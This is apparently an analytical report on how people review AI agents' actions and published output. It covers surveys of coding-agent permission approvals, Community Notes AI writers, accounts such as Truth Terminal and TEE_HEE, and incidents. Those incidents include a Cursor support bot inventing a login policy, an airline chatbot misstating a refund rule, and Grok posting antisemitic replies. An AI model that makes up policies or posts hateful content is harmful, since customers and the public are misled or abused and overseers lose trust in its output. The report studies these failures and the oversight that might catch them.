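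Surveys suggest that some people replace approval with monitoring, while others just check less. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a third of 107 software practitioners had become less careful about permission requests over time.

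Monitoring suits software better than public posts, which customers may read before anyone can correct them. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare software before release, and that the shift to monitoring may be slower where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. These results are more encouraging than the experiments in which agents hardly ever asked for help, although the records do not show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

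### How often a person is involved

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats such estimates as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Text written by a person can look like supervision even if the agent is only processing it, and so could a customer's question to a shop's agent.

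Some review also happens where the API cannot record it. If the shop's agent places a draft in a queue on the shop's own server and an employee approves it an hour later, the tool call would appear to involve nobody. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the records, and the true share of actions that a person checks could be higher or lower.

Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and most public replies would belong in the same group. The 73% average is a poor measure of how often people review such messages, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of all the calls and customer service for at most a few percent. Counting calls also gives more weight to long jobs, so a coding agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as an agent that posts one harmful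 reply.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs.

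Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the rate does not measure how carefully they read. If 20 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who refuses all 20 and ten harmless ones approves 97%, and so does a user who refuses 30 harmless prompts and approves every dangerous one. Telling these users apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, as in the experiment where professional testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

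The 97% also leaves out everyone who had stopped seeing prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If the least patient users had already turned off the prompts, those who still answered them were probably more attentive than average.

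In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which allowed more than one answer, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. If half of all users read every request carefully and recognised the dangerous ones, they alone would stop far more than one in seven dangerous requests. The testers were different people working on an assigned task, but the contrast suggests that many people overestimate how carefully they read or can't recognise a dangerous command when they read it.

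Users are likely to review a plan better than a single command, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language, arrives before the agent has done anything, and can be checked against what they wanted, which they already understand. A single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous 20 steps. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

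However, the gap between 3% and 39% could arise even if users review plans no more closely than individual steps. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and the objections are independent, a plan with 16 steps has a 39% chance of containing at least one the user objects to. This matches the real figure only because of the number of steps chosen, but it shows how much bundling can raise the rejection rate.

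Rejecting a plan is often a normal part of drafting, like asking a colleague for another version, and wastes little effort because the work has not begun, whereas rejecting a command interrupts a job already under way. Users may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or they have strong views about it. A fair test would hide the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a single command for others, then compare how many noticed.

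Automated review began to replace manual approval as Claude Code's default on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The February figures measured how many people switched away from manual approval, while later records will measure how many switch back to it. A fall in manual approvals after August would therefore reflect the new default more than users' preferences.

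### How much control people want and how much they keep

Workers generally want more involvement than AI experts consider necessary. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts rate 844 tasks in 104 occupations on a five-point Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3 the person and the AI are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

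Workers chose H3 most often in 47 of the 104 occupations. They wanted a higher level than the experts thought necessary on almost half of the tasks. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5, whereas the experts mostly chose H1 for proofreaders. Workers in arts, design and media favoured full automation for 17% of their tasks, compared with 46% across all occupations. Several said they would accept help with tedious or administrative work but not with creating content.

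These ratings measure more than preference. The survey asked how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively, so a worker who thought AI incompetent in early 2025 would have given a high rating even if they would gladly have handed the task over. Fear of losing a job could also raise ratings.

The scale also leaves out the decision to publish. An agent that writes an acceptable reply without help has done an H1 task, whether it posts the reply itself or waits for an employee's approval. An editor who wants to write every sentence prefers a very different mode from one who accepts a machine's draft but insists on approving the final version.

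Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the same scale to 249,834 chatbot conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026, using summaries that a model had classified and grouped to protect privacy. In 72% of the conversations the person led and the AI assisted (H4), while in 18% the AI worked alone or almost alone (H1 or H2). H1 and H2 were much more common for some documents, reaching 59% for presentation slides.

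The 72% partly reflects how a chatbot works. People have to type requests and usually decide what happens to the answer, so a person is present even if they supervise very little. The sample excluded Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products, and users who keep a high level of control in a chat might not supervise an agent as closely.

The conversations show more about how people treat a draft. The model sorted them into four levels of stakes, from private tasks with no lasting consequences to work such as legal filings, where errors can be severe and hard to reverse. Users took the text unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest. They substantially reworked it in 46% of the lowest-stakes conversations, 60% at the second-highest level and 52% at the highest. At the highest level, people asked for explanations more often and adapted or criticised the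 text less often.

The researchers worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. They may be right, but asking for an explanation can also be a way of checking. A lawyer who asks why a contract contains a certain clause may then rewrite the clause in another program, and the conversation would not show the change. People who copied a draft unchanged may also have edited it before sending it.

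The classifications are uncertain. The researchers tested each category on ten public conversations. The model at first agreed with their labels only 56% of the time, and they rewrote its instructions until it got all ten right. Since they adjusted the instructions to fit those examples, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. A difference as large as that between 72% and 18% is probably real, but a shift of a few points between levels of stakes could come from classifier error.

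### Agents in business use

Companies that put agents into regular use often allow them only a few steps without human intervention. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in live or pilot use. In 68% of the systems for which they had an answer, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five.

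However, a limit on steps does not guarantee that anyone reviews the output. The shop's agent needs only three steps to look up an order, read the returns policy and post a reply, so it could answer three customers before reaching a limit of ten. According to the interviews, in systems that served people outside the company, the agent typically assisted an expert who made the final check, and some teams required a person's approval at critical steps.

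Some teams used selective review. They had a model score its confidence in each response and sent the low-confidence cases to experts. They also checked a random sample of the rest, which can reveal errors in responses with high confidence scores.

Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 teams interviewed needed answers in real time. An agent that prepares insurance requests overnight can leave them for a clinician to read in the morning. That may not work for a shop that promises an answer within a minute, because it has much less time for review.

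Human checking was the most common way to evaluate these systems, reported by 74% of respondents, but only 31 people answered that question. Evaluation included tests during development as well as checks on live outputs. Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through professional networks and finished collecting data in November 2025. They present their percentages as a description of leading practice at the time rather than an estimate for all companies.

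### Customers and marketing teams

Recent customer service surveys are mostly about whether customers can reach a person. The business research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and 87% considered it essential that companies using generative AI offer this option. It protects customers who know that something has gone wrong. However, a customer who gets a confident, false answer about a recalled kettle has no reason to ask for an employee, so the option cannot replace output review.

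In another survey, of 321 customer service leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 85% were expanding the responsibilities of their human staff as AI reduced the number of contacts, while 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI by early 2027. Gartner describes a shift towards higher-value tasks, which suggests that staff are taking over difficult conversations more than checking the AI's replies. Staff who handle only difficult cases see few of the routine answers in which an agent might repeat the same mistake.

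Marketing is closer to the shop's problem because the text usually goes to the public. *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) covers a July survey of 75 marketing leaders at larger British organisations. Only 27% always reviewed AI outputs before using them, and 12% rarely or almost never did. With a sample this small, the true share that always review could plausibly be from 18% to 38%.

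Markup AI's *The AI Trust Gap* (2025) reports that 77% of marketers relied on a mix of manual review and spot checks. The company sells content-checking software, so it has a commercial reason to present human review as a bottleneck. The two surveys are compatible, since a team that spot-checks its articles reviews some outputs and publishes others unread. A team that says it reviews AI content can therefore be doing anything from fully editing every article to glancing at one in 20.

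### Whether people choose the right mode

The popularity of a mode is weak evidence that it works. Results would be better evidence, but it is hard to tell whether the mode or something else caused them. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The product was improving during those months, so employees may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. The success rate also relies on a model's classification of which tasks succeeded.

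*AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research blog of the software analytics company Jellyfish, used another set of Claude Code records and classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. It measured supervision as the share of a turn in which the person was active. This measure can easily mislead, because it counts someone who silently reads the agent's work for an hour as absent, and a long turn will nearly always score low. Lightly supervised long turns produced about 11 times as much code as closely supervised ones, but the amount of code is not a measure of its quality.

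The autonomy developers give an agent seems to depend more on the developer than on the type of task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave an agent in each of 11 activities, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%. The rest includes each developer's own adjustments from one activity to another, so developers do supervise some activities more than others, but they do not agree on which ones need it.

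People did not reliably review agents' actions more carefully when the stakes were higher. For six of seven kinds of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

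These developers may have other protections, such as tests or restricted access, that make a single approval less important. Many also check the finished work. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, yet 61% of that group often approved actions without close review. A record of their approvals would make them look careless because it would leave out the later review, when they do most of their checking.

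For the shop, reading the finished reply matters more than approving the steps that led to it. If employees could choose how closely to read, one might check every price against the website while another approved any reply that sounded polite, and how well customers were protected from bad replies would depend on who was on shift.

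## Four AI systems that publish, and who decides what they post

An organisation that reviews its AI system's posts usually does so in private, so readers cannot see what the reviewers changed or held back. Four projects have described their arrangements publicly. Truth Terminal is an AI account on the social network X, and the account's operator chooses what it posts. TEE_HEE, another X account, was built in 2024 so that for a week its developers could not post or delete anything. Claude's Corner, which began in 2026, publishes a retired Anthropic model's essays, which staff read but do not edit. In Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, AI systems now write more than half of the notes the public sees, and volunteers decide which notes appear.

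| System | Who writes | What people can do before publication | Pace | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | A language model, steered by its operator | Select and block | Whenever the operator posts | Almost nothing |
| TEE_HEE | A language model | Nothing for seven days, except cut the power | A post every 30 minutes | That the developers had no access to the account |
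| Claude's Corner | A retired language model | Block, but not edit | An essay a week | Only the company's description of the process |
| Community Notes | AI systems and volunteers | Rate notes, which releases them or leaves them hidden | Usually hours after the draft | Notes, ratings and the scoring software |

### Selecting posts for Truth Terminal

The researcher Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal on an open-source Llama model and trained it on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reports that Ayrey wanted an AI copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting model wrote like an attention-seeking teenager.

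Ayrey described the process to CIP as selecting branches. The model generates several ways to continue a text, Ayrey picks one, and the model continues from there. With three options at each of five points, for example, followers see one of 243 possible posts.

Selecting gives a person much more influence than blocking does. Suppose one in 20 of a model's candidate posts contains a certain joke. If a person blocks 5% of the candidates, none of which contain the joke, the joke's share of the published posts rises only from 5% to about 5.3%. If the person instead chooses each post from 20 candidates and picks the joke whenever it comes up, its share rises to about 64%. The model wrote every word in both cases, but in the second the person largely decided what the account is about. In this sense Ayrey is partly the author of Truth Terminal's posts.

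Blocking turns into selecting if the person can keep asking for another draft. A reviewer who refuses 19 drafts and posts the twentieth has chosen one out of 20, even though each decision was a yes or no. An editor can go further and add words the model never produced.

The investor Marc Andreessen sent the Truth Terminal project $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October 2024, cryptocurrency traders responded to Truth Terminal's posts by creating and promoting a token called Goatseus Maximus, or $GOAT. Its price rose until the tokens allocated to Truth Terminal were worth more than a million dollars. Whoever chooses the posts of an account that owns a token has some influence over the token's price, whatever their intentions. Buyers therefore had a reason to care how much of the account's output Ayrey chose, but they had no way to find out.

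Ayrey's account of the model gives good reason to keep a person between it and the public. Ayrey told CIP that it "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler", and recalled early replies so personal and disturbing that they seemed likely to ruin a week's sleep. Strangers who wrote to an unsupervised version could have received similar replies. Ayrey also described being persuaded by the model's humour to act on its behalf. A reviewer who finds a system's output funny or compelling may be less likely to block it.

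### A week without an operator

Filtering can protect readers, but it also makes them less sure that they are reading a machine's own words. Developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots built TEE_HEE to remove that doubt, and cited Truth Terminal as an example of the problem. An operator may pass on the model's words faithfully, but with the account password they can also write, change or delete posts without followers noticing. A promise not to interfere does not solve this, because nobody can check it and people cannot deliberately forget a password.

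TEE_HEE's developers therefore gave up their access to its account. Protected hardware kept the password from them for seven days while the agent posted every 30 minutes. Outsiders could check a certificate showing that the published program had sole control of the account. Nous Research concluded that an AI account without such proof is "a sophisticated puppet" rather than an agent.

The certificate let followers be fairly sure that no developer had touched the account since the launch, but not that the posts were free of human influence. People wrote the agent's program and chose its model before the week began, so they could shape its posts in advance. The model also ran through an outside service, which the developers had to trust to carry out their requests faithfully.

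To get this proof, the developers gave up the power to review, edit or correct anything. At one post every half hour, the agent could publish 336 posts in the week. If one had defamed somebody, the developers could not have taken it down. They could have stopped new posts by cutting the power to the machine, but the old ones would have stayed up. X could still have deleted a post or suspended the account, so the arrangement depended on the platform as the last safeguard. That may be acceptable for a week-long experiment that nobody relies on, but a shop that had told customers a recalled kettle was safe could not reasonably wait seven days to correct the mistake.

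Nous Research also mentions a less drastic method, in which the agent signs its posts with a secret key that no person holds. An operator could hold back or delete posts but could not forge or alter them. Followers would know that the signed posts came from the agent, but not how many others the operator had withheld. Publishing every rejected draft would reveal the number, but it would also show readers the text the operator meant to block.

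### Reading without editing

Anthropic chose a compromise between autonomy and review for Claude's Corner, a newsletter written by its model Claude Opus 3. The company retired the model on 5 January 2026 after a "retirement interview", in which the model's answers expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Staff suggested a blog. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic promised weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would read each essay and post it by hand, but they would not edit it and would set a high bar for a veto. The essays appear on Substack, as Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* reports.

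Reading each essay carefully takes little effort at this pace. Three months of weekly essays come to about 13 texts, roughly as many as the shop's agent drafts in an hour. Staff can take as long as they like over each one because no reader is waiting for an answer.

Leaving the text unedited suits the project's purpose. Anthropic describes the blog as an attempt to take the model's preferences seriously, and readers curious about what Opus 3 would write would learn little from prose that staff had edited. Staff still influence the essays through the prompts. Anthropic planned to try several approaches, from very short prompts to supplying earlier essays, news or company updates. If an essay discusses a recent event in AI safety, a reader cannot tell whether the model would have raised it without a prompt that mentioned it.

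Anthropic also said that Opus 3 does not speak for the company, which does not necessarily endorse its views. This makes it easier to keep a high bar for vetoes, because an eccentric essay does not commit Anthropic to anything, whereas the shop cannot so easily disown its agent's refund promises.

The announcement included no criteria for vetoing an essay and no commitment to disclose vetoes. Readers would see an essay every week whether staff had approved everything or had quietly replaced a blocked essay with another. They therefore have to trust Anthropic about what it blocks, much as Truth Terminal's followers have to trust Ayrey about how he selects posts.

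Anthropic had tried the opposite approach in 2025 with Claude Explains, a short-lived blog where people edited the model's drafts. Readers of an explanatory article mainly want it to be correct and clear, so editing helps them. But an edited article is poor evidence of how well the model writes, because readers can't tell which parts the editor supplied. An organisation has to decide whether it is offering a useful article or a demonstration of the model's writing before it can decide whether its reviewers should edit.

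### How Community Notes decides what appears

Readers of a fact-check, too, care more about whether it is right than about who wrote it. On X, volunteers can propose a short note that corrects a misleading post or adds context. Other volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and it appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes alongside people, with only people rating them. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the programme's own engineers. A label on the rating form and the note's detail page identifies AI-written notes.

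The scoring software treats each rating as the sum of four parts: the average rating, the rater's overall generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. It infers the viewpoints from past ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), to be shown, a note must have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further tests. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the praise and the helpfulness score stays low. A note can therefore collect dozens of mostly favourable ratings and remain hidden.

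The software also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. A note whose ratings average 0.6 after the adjustments for generosity and viewpoint needs 18 of them to reach 0.40, and a note averaging 0.5 needs 36. A favourable but lukewarm rating can push a note that has just passed the threshold back below it.

In this form of output review, no single reviewer can release anything, so one careless approval does little damage. However, Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes off the platform.

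The review is not private, either, because volunteers have to see a draft to rate it. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note claiming that a television clip of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. The clip was new, and the rule worked as intended, so the note was never approved. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that has since disappeared. The shop's reviewers can avoid this problem by keeping drafts on its own server.

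### How drafting outgrew rating

AI writers submitted 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while human volunteers continued to write between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street. By June, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, was submitting about 40,000 notes in four weeks.

AI's share of the notes that the public sees rose even faster. CJR put it at 5–10% a day in the autumn of 2025, and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found about 18% in early January 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes. X itself ran the most productive accounts, as the paper by Miller and colleagues later made clear, though Indicator had described the people behind the bots in May as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. DiResta reported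 in *Briefing* (2026) that in September six accounts using the Community Writer produced 55% of all visible notes and more than 90% of the notes that AI writers submitted.

Several models check the Community Writer's work before any volunteer sees it. One predicts which posts are likely to end up with a visible note. Two others research those posts and write up to three drafts each, and another selects the best from each set. Further models reject drafts that seem unnecessary, poorly sourced or similar to recent failures. In June the system produced about 240,000 drafts. Automated checks removed 83% of them, and about 3,600 of the roughly 40,000 submitted became visible.

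The system also checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if a model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, and Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer produced 52% of the visible notes in June while using only 22% of the ratings. But a few early raters can get a note deleted before most others have seen it.

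Even so, volunteers reach a decision on only a small share of notes. In October 2026, DiResta found that 88% of all notes had the status "Needs More Ratings". That name is partly misleading, because only about 54% of undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for display. The rest had at least ten but lacked enough agreement. If both figures hold for the same notes, nearly half of all notes have too few ratings and about 40% lack agreement.

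This backlog predates AI writers. Fortune (2025) reported on an analysis of 1.76 million notes from 2021 to early 2025, more than 90% of which X had never published. The undecided share has stayed fairly stable for three years, but more notes are waiting because the total has grown. Indicator warned in 2025 that people would have to do more rating because AI contributors could write notes but not rate them.

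Volunteers supply more ratings than the backlog suggests. R Street's totals imply an average of about 79 ratings per note, nearly eight times the effective minimum. But volunteers choose what to rate, so some notes get hundreds of ratings and others almost none. The shop's single reviewer will eventually clear the queue if arrivals slow down, whereas a neglected note on X may never get a decision.

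Laprevotte identified 178,783 notes that would appear if they received more ratings like those they already had. Among the older ones, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day. The notes that do appear arrive an average of 26 hours after the post, when most of its audience has usually seen it. Faster drafting shortens only the first part of that delay. The largest feed of posts open to AI writers includes some that are less than nine minutes old, but R Street found that a typical AI note then waited about six hours for a decision.

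X tries to match the supply of AI notes to what raters approve. A new AI writer may submit ten notes a day. X calculates each writer's success rate by subtracting rejected notes from visible ones and dividing by the total. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. A run of rejections can cut the limit to two a day. These limits apply to each account, but X operates several accounts. The Community Writer averaged more than 1,400 notes a day in June, almost three times one account's maximum.

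Laprevotte proposes changing the decision rule instead. A note would appear if, on each of eight measures, its ratings were at least as strong as those of several notes X had already published, and if no rejected note had stronger ratings. Applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule would have published 35,945 that X did not, and a sample of raters judged these about as helpful as the notes only X published. But it would have missed about a quarter of the notes X did publish. The rule also still has to wait for the first ratings, and notes published under both rules would typically have appeared only 0.9 hours earlier.

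### Whether AI notes are better

R Street compared the results of all AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| Result | All AI notes | All human notes | The researchers' AI notes | Human notes on the same posts |
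|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

AI notes appeared twice as often as human notes overall, but less often on the same posts. This is partly because AI writers can respond only to posts that users have already flagged. Users want a correction on these posts, which raises the AI notes' success rate. But AI writers have to wait for enough flags, so human notes often come first. In Li and Bakker's sample, human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes had 22.

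Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all judged the AI notes more helpful on average, although the advantage was smaller towards the political extremes. Raters praised the AI notes' neutral language and sources. Li and Bakker designed the AI writer they evaluated, so their result applies to a carefully built system and not to every bot on X.

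R Street also calculated the success rate among notes on which raters had reached a decision, which was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. This measure favours AI partly because it excludes the more than 70% of AI notes that had no decision. Raters may have ignored some of those because they saw no point in the correction.

The AI advantage in visibility seems to have narrowed as the volume grew. About 9% of the notes the Community Writer submitted became visible in June, half the earlier AI rate and about the same as the rate for human notes in R Street's data. The figures are not fully comparable, because the Community Writer deletes many of its own notes early. It also works on posts for which fewer users have requested a note, which are harder to choose from.

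The most common complaint about AI notes is that they weren't needed. Among ratings that called an AI note unhelpful, 51% gave this reason, compared with 42% for human notes. Some AI notes corrected a joke as though it were a factual claim. Assuming a minute and a half per rating, R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours reading AI notes they considered unnecessary. False positives from the AI writer therefore take up reviewers' time even when the reviewers do their job well.

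A note that raters find helpful is not necessarily true. CJR found AI notes with obvious errors, such as one that assumed Donald Trump had left office for good in 2021, but volunteers kept those off the platform. Less obvious errors may be more likely to get through. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was harder to check, raters complained slightly more often that a note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect. This may be because notes on difficult claims are incomplete rather than wrong, or because raters failed to notice the additional errors.

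The consensus requirement also blocks accurate notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes a bot that drafts notes about American elections. Several models check the drafts, then DiResta approves each one before volunteers rate it. When influencers claimed that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, the Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement disputed the claim. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none appeared. An extra reviewer can make a note more accurate but can't make raters agree, and in a partisan dispute their disagreement may be what keeps a note from appearing.

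### What happens when volunteers can ask for changes

Volunteers who rate an ordinary note can't edit it. In February 2026, X began testing an alternative, described in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. An experienced contributor requests a note, an AI system drafts it, and feedback from other people leads to new versions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of these "collaborative notes" had become visible, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone.

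This does not show that feedback made the text worse, because half of the collaborative notes attracted five raters or fewer. A note effectively needs ten, and the median was 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Volunteers also have to come back to rate each revision. Only about 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second, and 22% rated the fifth. The shop's employee can correct a wrong number and post the reply at once, but a crowd has to read the corrected version again. Editing therefore takes a lot of raters' effort when approval depends on many people, even if each change is an improvement.

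### Who decides which corrections get written

X presented Community Notes as a way to give users, rather than the company, control over fact-checking. DiResta argues that X has regained much of that control now that its own accounts write most of the visible notes. Miller and colleagues reply in effect that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers, has the same per-account limits and depends on the same raters. Both points are correct. The rules are the same for everyone, but X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay for both.

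The raters' veto also applies only to proposed notes. On 42% of posts with a visible note, only AI systems had written one. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the AI note good enough, but people may have seen that a draft existed and moved on without judging it closely. Volunteers remain important as writers, since 30% of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

Users' requests determine which posts reach the Community Writer, and its software then selects which of them get a draft. The software was trained to predict which posts would end up with a visible note, and in the largest feed it dropped 83% of the posts. Such a filter will tend to drop posts on subjects where raters seldom agree, including the partisan rumours that DiResta's bot is meant to correct. Raters cannot approve a correction that the software never submitted, though they can write one themselves.

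## Incidents with and without human review

Organisations often reveal how they check an AI system's output only after a public failure, when an apology, a tribunal ruling or a news report may show who was supposed to read what. In the first five incidents below, nobody read the output before it reached outsiders. In the next three, somebody was responsible for checking the text, but the errors got through.

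### Wrong answers to customers

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price flights for about C$1,640 and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

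Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligently made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It added that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

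The tribunal awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. The ruling contains two addition errors of C$10 each, so by its own figures the damages should have been C$20 higher. People also publish mistakes in carefully prepared documents, so a fair comparison with an AI system must include the human error rate.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. ChatGPT did not yet exist when Moffatt asked his question, so the chatbot may well have chosen from stored answers. If so, an employee could have checked the stored answer against the linked page once and corrected it for every later customer. Approving each reply would have cost far more and made customers wait. Nearly three months after Moffatt's question, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could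 update the chatbot.

If an employee costs C$30 an hour, a half-minute check costs 25 cents, so the C$812 award would pay for about 3,250 checks. With a catch rate of 60%, reviewing every answer would pay for itself if more than about one in 1,950 answers would otherwise lead to a loss of that size. But most customers who receive a wrong answer never bring a claim, so few wrong answers cost the airline this much.

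In the second case, a customer support bot invented a policy. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One user emailed support, and a bot called "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that no such policy existed. According to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*, the supposed policy allowed only one device per subscription, and the company corrected the claim three hours later.

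The reply was a private email, but the customer posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News. Users then reported cancelling their subscriptions. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations, so the cost to Cursor is unknown.

A reviewer might not have stopped this reply, because Cursor had recently changed how it secured users' sessions, which made a new login rule sound plausible. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, a software fault on slow connections apparently caused the logouts. A support employee who didn't know this would have had to search for the policy to find out that it did not exist. Requiring the bot to link to the published text of any policy it states would have caught the error more reliably. Email at least leaves time for such a check, because customers do not expect an answer within seconds.

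### Posts and forms from unattended systems

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, at least three hours before that period ended.

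Almost any human reviewer would have recognised these posts as unacceptable, but a person could not have read every reply from a bot that answers users across a large social network. Testing the update on a few hundred typical questions before its release would have taken far less work. Even reading a small sample of live replies might have helped. If one reply in 100 was antisemitic, an employee reading one random reply a minute would have had a 95% chance of seeing an antisemitic one within five hours. Sampling finds a sudden, widespread failure much sooner than a rare one.

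xAI had already promised a different kind of review. After an incident in May 2025, which it blamed on an unauthorised change, the company said it would prevent anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. American lawmakers asked what had come of that promise in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). If xAI's explanation is right, the old instructions returned through a change to the surrounding code, which a review of prompt edits alone could miss.

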